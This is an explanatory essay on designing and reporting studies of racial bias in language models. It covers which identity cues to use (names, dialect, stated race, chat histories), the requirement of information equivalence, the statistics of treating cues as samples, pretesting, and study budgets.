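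Names differ in more than class. Elder and Hayes compiled one of the lists that Tonneau and colleagues used. For *Signaling race, ethnicity, and gender with names* (2023), they had people rate 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics, and the ratings varied widely even among names for the same race and gender. Johfre points out in *What Age Is in a Name?* (2020) that names chosen to signal race may also signal age. For example, the Tzioumis list represents Black women with Ernestine and Hattie, while the Rosenman list uses Jakyra and Taniyah.

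Language models respond to several of these characteristics too. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models choose between pairs of first names to complete a sentence. Across 300,000 responses, gender had the largest effect on the choice, followed by age and the name's popularity, then race. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ranked names by their models' internal representation of class. Between 59% and 94% of name pairs were in the same order as in a survey of Americans, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

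### The requirement of information equivalence

In such experiments, a cue should change what people believe about the attribute under study without changing their other beliefs about the person. The political scientists Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey named this condition "information equivalence" in 2018. Crabtree and colleagues note that when a cue fails this condition, the problem can also be described as a threat to construct validity, because a name that signals both race and class is an inadequate operationalisation of race.

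When this condition fails, a model can show a racial gap without responding to race. Suppose a model recommends $2,000 more to users it assumes are middle class, and is 20 percentage points less likely to assume this about users with Black names. It will then recommend $400 less on average to those users.

A violation does not always matter, because people may form a belief and not act on it. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring class from the names on their résumés. In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, Butler and Homola tested this with an audit study with many aliases, and Crabtree and colleagues cite it as evidence that class signals did not influence the responses. The same can be true of models, according to the title of *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026). To explain a gap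 by class, researchers therefore have to show both that a name suggests a lower class and that class affects the outcome.

### Whether to control for class, topic and style

One response is to treat everything a cue carries besides race as a confounder and control for it. A researcher can match names on the mother's education, state each user's occupation, hold the topic of conversation fixed, or add these variables to a regression. This approach suits a test of whether a model treats people differently *because* it takes them to be Black. If the gap disappears when class is held fixed, that claim looks much less plausible.

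Race may not be something that remains once a cue's other associations are subtracted. The political scientists Sen and Wasow argued in 2016 that race is a bundle of elements, including skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and class. On their view, researchers can study the effects of individual elements but should not expect to isolate a single underlying effect of race. The legal scholar Kohler-Hausmann went further in 2019, arguing that a racial category is made up of social relations and meanings, so asking what would happen if we changed someone's race and nothing else rests on a misunderstanding of what race is. If she is right, subtracting the features that give the category its meaning would remove race itself.

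Dialect illustrates the objection. If a researcher removes every difference in wording between an AAVE prompt and its standard English version, the prompts become identical and no racial cue remains. Adjusting for reading grade and sentence structure removes part of the cue in the same way.

The objection is weaker against other adjustments. The brackets around a memory note and the length of a chatbot's replies are not part of being Black. Researchers can remove effects like these whichever view they hold, and comparing Black and White users with the same type of cue already removes most of them. The hard cases are features that differ between groups, such as dialect, the topics people discuss and the class associations of names.

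For those features, the unadjusted gap describes how outcomes differ between users who write or are named in these ways. Morla and colleagues take this approach, describing any gap in their benchmark as a response to everything a name carries, not to race alone. The adjusted gap is useful for finding a cause, provided that the adjustment does not introduce errors, which can happen when it controls for something the cue has changed.

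A Black user who gets worse legal advice because of their grammar is just as badly off whether or not the model infers their race. But a developer fixing the problem needs to know the cause, since training a model to ignore a stated race may not change how it responds to dialect features such as "done had".

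## How to design and report a study that uses several cues

The number of cues a study needs and how closely their results have to agree depend on the claim researchers want to make. A developer who wants to stop dialect from affecting a model's advice needs a different study from a regulator who wants to know whether Black users get worse advice.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This model treats this list of names differently from that one | Enough names and answers, but no other cue |
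| This model is biased by race | Group differences that agree across cue types |
| Black users get worse advice from this model | The answers for each cue, weighted by how often Black and White users give that cue |

The narrowest claim is sometimes enough. If an app gives the model a user's first name and nothing else about them, the difference between names is what matters to the app's users.

The last claim is the hardest to support. Suppose a model recommends a doctor to Black users more often than to White users by 2 percentage points when the cue is dialect and by 3 when it is a stated race. With names there is no difference, and with earlier conversations the rate is 1 point lower for Black users. The plain average is +1. But suppose that 60% of real prompts come with an earlier conversation, 30% with a name, 8% in dialect and 2% with a stated race. The weighted average is then

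0.60 × (−1) + 0.30 × 0 + 0.08 × 2 + 0.02 × 3 = −0.38

so in practice the model recommends a doctor slightly less often to Black users.

This calculation assumes that Black and White users give each cue equally often. If they don't, a gap can appear without any bias in the ordinary sense. Suppose that stating any race makes a "Yes" 5 percentage points more likely, and that 10% of Black users state their race but only 2% of White users do. The rate of "Yes" answers is then 0.4 points higher for Black users, although a comparison of Black and White statements shows no difference.

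Tonneau and colleagues accept that any overall disparity depends on how such cues are distributed across groups in real use, and they call for more research on how people express identity. Real prompts also combine cues. A user with a typically Black name may write in AAVE and have a long history with the chatbot, and the combined effect of these cues may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Sampling whole conversations from real users avoids some of these problems because each person brings their own mix of cues.

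### One effect of race, or many responses to signals

Researchers disagree about what a study with several cues should look for. One goal is to find an effect of race that holds however the prompt conveys race. The other, which Tonneau and colleagues adopted in their revised paper, is to explain responses to particular signals. They write that the aim of auditing a cue "is not to recover a cue-invariant demographic parameter".

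To show a cue-invariant effect, a researcher would need to find a group difference that has the same sign for every cue type and the same size to within a margin chosen in advance. The difference should also predict new results. For example, the researcher could estimate it from names, conversations and explicit statements, then write down a prediction for dialect before running the dialect prompts.

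A researcher who studies particular signals might aim to show that one grammatical feature of AAVE lowers the salary a model recommends. The effect would have to recur with new speakers and sentences, and disappear when the researcher removes the feature. The finding would hold even if names had no effect on the salary.

A researcher who looks only for what the cues share will discard a dialect effect that no other cue reproduces, even though it affects everyone who writes in that dialect. Studying the signals separately avoids this, but it lets the researcher treat any disagreement between cues as another finding. Results can count against this approach only if each effect must also replicate with new examples.

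The two goals also need different evidence about the cue. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) separates the validity of a score from the validity of a manipulation, which depends on whether changing the prompt engages the mechanism that the causal claim requires. In one of its examples, a model is told that everyone agrees with some statement. The model may then agree too, but perhaps only because such phrases precede agreement in its training text, not because of anything like a fear of exclusion. Similarly, the name "Tyrone" may change an answer without engaging anything that should be called a response to race. This is a serious problem for a claim that the model is biased by race, but it hardly affects a claim about names.

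### Why millions of prompts do not replace more cues

Write the estimated group difference for cue type c as

y_c = μ + δ_c + e_c

where μ is the overall effect, δ_c is the part specific to that cue type, and e_c is the noise from having a limited number of answers. If δ_c has variance τ² across cue types, and a difference measured on n questions has noise variance σ²/n, the average over C cue types has

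standard error = sqrt( (τ² + σ²/n) / C )

Adding questions shrinks σ²/n but leaves τ² alone.

The four differences in the doctor example were +2, −1, 0 and +3 points. Their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is 1.83, so the standard error is 1.83 / √4, or 0.91. With four values there are three degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96, and the 95% interval runs from about −1.9 to 3.9. The interval is calculated only from these four values, so it would be the same however many prompts each value came from.

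Suppose τ is 1.83, each question gets one answer per group, and about half the answers are "Yes". With four cue types and 5,000 questions for each, the standard error is 1.04. Increasing the number of questions to a million per cue type lowers it only to 0.91. Using eight cue types with 5,000 questions each would lower it to 0.74, with 1% as many questions in total as the million-question design.

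A researcher who cares only about these four cue types can ignore the differences between them when calculating the error of their average. With a million questions per cue type, that average is 1.0 ± 0.07, but this interval applies only to these four. If they were a random sample of cue types, a 95% prediction interval for a fifth would run from −5.5 to +7.5.

The psychologist Herbert H. Clark made this argument about words in a 1973 paper, *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. If people in an experiment read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, testing more people makes the result more certain for those 40 words. But the evidence that nouns in general are easier to read also depends on how much reading times vary from word to word. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that in extreme cases the false positive rate was at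 least ten times the intended rate, which is at least 50% for a test at the 5% level.

Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) argued in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"* that psychologists had misunderstood when Clark's correction was necessary. If experimenters carefully match the items or use each one in every condition, differences between items don't distort the comparison between conditions. Studies of cues can use every question with every cue, but they can't use every name in every condition, because Tyrone can't serve as both a typically Black and a typically White name.

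The number of names limits precision, however many questions the study uses. If the average effects of names from the same group have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two groups has a standard error of 1.26 points with five names per group and 0.40 points with 50.

Treating cue *types* as a sample is more doubtful. A researcher can draw names at random from birth records, but no one has a list of all cue types to draw from. Researchers usually use the types they find convenient, and an address, a photograph or the name of a school might behave like none of them. Treating cue types as a sample also assumes that there is no prior reason to expect one to differ from another. But there is reason to expect explicit statements to differ, because developers train models to be careful when a prompt names a race.

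The result also depends on how the researcher counts cue types. If the researcher in the example had used three name lists, each giving 0, and entered them as three cue types, the interval would shrink to between −0.9 and 2.2, even though the extra lists would add no information about how cue types differ. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a statistics post about the general problem, acknowledges that the correct approach is debatable in some situations, and this seems to be one of them.

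Researchers can reasonably treat names, conversations and wordings as samples, and cue types as cases they chose. The results for each cue type then apply only to that type. But a claim that a model is "biased by race" also covers cues the researcher hasn't tested. For that claim, the wide interval, which treats cue types as a sample too, is a better guide than the narrow one, even if it is rough.

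### From pretest to published result

**Pretesting the cues.** Before using a cue, researchers should check whether people recognise which group it suggests. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) built a bias benchmark from characteristics that suggest a group, such as wrinkles for an old person or praying namaz for a Muslim. They took 140 candidates from ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations, and asked 200 undergraduates which group each one suggested, with "Don't know" as an option. After excluding six students for rushing or failing attention checks, they had 27 judgements per cue.

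Vedula and colleagues kept a cue if Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was at least 0.60. If chance produces agreement a third of the time, this requires about 85% of the students to give the same answer. Only 64 cues passed. None of the candidates for race did, including blue eyes for White people, so the researchers dropped race from the benchmark. The students came from a single undergraduate population, and other people might have agreed on more of the racial cues. Still, anyone who picks such cues by intuition may choose ones that people don't agree on.

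Researchers should also pretest the cues on the model, since a null result means little if the model never registered the group. But those who want to know how the model treats ordinary users shouldn't discard every cue it misses. Many Black users have names that a model would not label as Black, and keeping only the obvious names would exaggerate how much names matter. Researchers should instead keep the weak cues and report how often the model recognised each one.

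Some cues directly affect the right answer to a question. Vedula and colleagues removed questions such as "who walks faster?" when a cue for old age involved walking. In a study of advice, a conversation about chest pain should not come before a question about whether to see a doctor.

**A study should use many examples of each type of cue.** This takes fewer queries than it seems, because a researcher can assign one random name to each question instead of asking every question with every name. Dialect prompts need versions from several speakers, and explicit statements need several wordings.

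Each cue should have a neutral counterpart of the same length and format. In one control condition, Vedula and colleagues replaced the cues with statements such as "Person A has a blue pen". When the question didn't contain enough information to choose between two people, the eight open-weight models correctly declined to choose at least 93% of the time with these neutral statements, but only 16% to 39% of the time with cues for a group, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. In a study of users, the counterpart could be a memory note about a favourite colour, a conversation with no demographic content, or an informal rewording in standard English.

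The cue's position also matters. Weeber and colleagues found stronger effects when identity appeared in the user's message than in the system prompt, and suggest this is because the user's message comes later. They note that an earlier study by Neumann and colleagues found the reverse. Until someone resolves this disagreement, researchers should either keep the position fixed or test both.

Researchers can separate race from an attribute that usually accompanies it, such as occupation, by varying the two independently. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) examines factorial survey experiments, a social science method in which respondents judge invented people whose attributes vary in this way. For example, typically Black and White names could each appear with a stated job as a cleaner and as a lawyer. With this method, however, models, like people, may give the answer that sounds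 acceptable. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* reports that this effect is particularly strong for gender and race, and in models trained to follow instructions.

**Repeated answers.** Weeber and colleagues sampled answers instead of reading the model's probabilities because users see only answers. That is a good reason to check some sampled answers even with an open model, where the probabilities take less computation and are more precise. Researchers who correlate changes from a sampled baseline also need separate baseline answers for each cue.

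The analysis should be fixed in advance, because using several cues gives a researcher several chances to find a difference that isn't real. With four independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, at least one will be significant 19% of the time. Weeber and colleagues ran 144 overall tests at the 1% level (24 comparisons for each of six cues), so one or two would be significant by chance even if the tests were perfectly calibrated. A plan should state the main comparison, the smallest difference that matters, the weight of each cue type, and what will count as disagreement. Morehouse and colleagues recommend "no-lose" experiments, which are informative whichever way they come out. A comparison of cues can be one if the researcher states in advance what agreement and disagreement would each imply.

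Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting each cue separately, with the range, instead of a single pooled value. In the doctor example, a reader who saw only the average of +1 would not know that one cue showed a difference in the opposite direction. But noise also produces a range. If all four true differences were equal and each estimate had a standard error of 1 point, the range would still average about 2.1 points. With eight cue types it would average about 2.8, so a study that tested more cues would look less consistent.

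Researchers should therefore report the standard errors alongside the range. They can also estimate how much of the spread is real by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimates. In the example, with standard errors of 1 point, this gives a variance of 3.33 − 1 = 2.33, or a real standard deviation of about 1.5 points. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only four cue types.

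### Realism against control

A memory note that reads "User is a Black male" changes little except the stated group, but few people's prompts contain such a note. Weeber and colleagues regard human conversation histories as the most realistic of their six cues, because every message after the first in a chat has one. They warn that very explicit cues may overestimate how much models adapt to users. Tonneau and colleagues point out, however, that natural cues differ in more ways at once, which makes any effect harder to explain.

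*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a tightly controlled measure predicts results on more realistic tasks. The controlled test gave a model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. For the realistic tasks, models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have some occupation, descriptions of imaginary product users, and short texts for people learning English. The study scored all four tasks for gender bias in three ways and checked whether models ranked similarly across tasks.

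The models' rankings on the controlled test agreed little with their rankings on the realistic tasks. The nine rank correlations averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57. With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected in any one comparison. The models are also old, comprising three sizes of Llama-2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. The study concerns the gender of characters that models invent, so it applies to the treatment of users only by analogy.

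Its other results suggest that realism alone isn't enough. Bias on one of the three realistic tasks barely predicted bias on the others, with average correlations of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. Testing bedtime stories apparently doesn't help predict bias in language exercises. Lum and colleagues advise testing the use one cares about, and they don't recommend their own tasks as a general replacement because no one has validated those tasks for realism.

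Short prompts are not especially stable. When Lum and colleagues reworded each test ten ways for the Llama-2 models, results varied more across wordings of the controlled test than across wordings of any of the realistic tasks. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2024) also found distortions in tests built from sentence templates, and conjectures that they come from markedness, the tendency of writers to mention a group mainly when it isn't the one readers would assume. On this account, a sentence that calls someone White is odder than one that calls someone Black, so two prompts that differ by a single word may still be badly matched.

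On questions without enough information to answer, *ImplicitBBQ* found that the open-weight models had an average bias score of 0.05 when the prompt named the groups and 0.32 when it described characteristics, on a scale where 1 is fully stereotypical. The control with neutral statements makes the format an unlikely explanation for this difference. But a model that learns only that Person A has wrinkles and Person B has smooth skin, and then has to say who has trouble remembering things, may take the wrinkles as a hint about the expected answer. The control can't rule this out, because a neutral detail such as a pen gives no such hint. A model can also guess without favoring stereotypical answers on average. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on these questions fell from 0.91 to 0.42 when the cues were implicit, yet its average bias score was 0.00.

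Morehouse and colleagues offer a framework called EcoLevels for choosing between such tests. Its three levels run from associations between words to naturalistic output, and the right level is the one that matches the research question. They consider a test ecologically valid if it resembles the task that the claim is about, so a word-association test is suitable for a claim about associations but poorly suited to one about medical advice.

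This suggests that studies of user cues should use realistic prompts to measure differences and controlled prompts to explain them. Real conversations can show whether users from two groups get different advice and by how much. If they do, the researcher can look for the cause by editing those conversations, changing the topic in one version and the spelling in another. A single cue meant to serve both purposes, such as a conversation that a language model writes in the voice of a Black user, risks being neither realistic nor well controlled. Weeber and colleagues cite work showing that models overuse racial markers when they write such personas.

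### What a small team can afford

Cost has limited most of these studies. Weeber and colleagues used only five names or conversations per persona, left out combinations such as Black women, and chose GPT-4o mini over the full model to save money. Vedula and colleagues ran their three closed models on a subset of 600 samples. If these were split evenly over six attributes and two kinds of cue, each combination would have about 50 samples, and a percentage based on 50 answers can easily be off by 14 points.

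A useful study can still be fairly small. Suppose a team has 1,000 questions, four cue types and two groups, and collects five answers per question for each combination of group and cue type, drawing names and conversations at random from 50 per group. That takes 40,000 answers. Collecting five more per question without cues, and five with a neutral version of each cue type, adds 25,000. The total is 65,000 per model, less than 0.5% of the number of prompts in Tonneau and colleagues' study.

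With "Yes" rates near 50%, the group difference for one cue type would have a standard error of about 1.1 points if individual names differ by 2 points as before. The team would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. Detecting a 1-point difference as reliably would require a standard error of 0.36 points, which is impossible with 50 names per group because variation among names alone contributes 0.40 points. The team would need roughly 200 names and 57,000 answers per group for that one cue type.

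When money is short, the team should cut models and questions before names, since using more names costs almost nothing. Conversations are the most expensive cue because they make prompts roughly four to seven times as long, and providers charge by length. Dropping them is a legitimate way to save money, but it removes the cue that best resembles ordinary use, so the study must make a narrower claim. A team that can afford only names can still publish a sound study if the title and abstract refer to "names" instead of "race".
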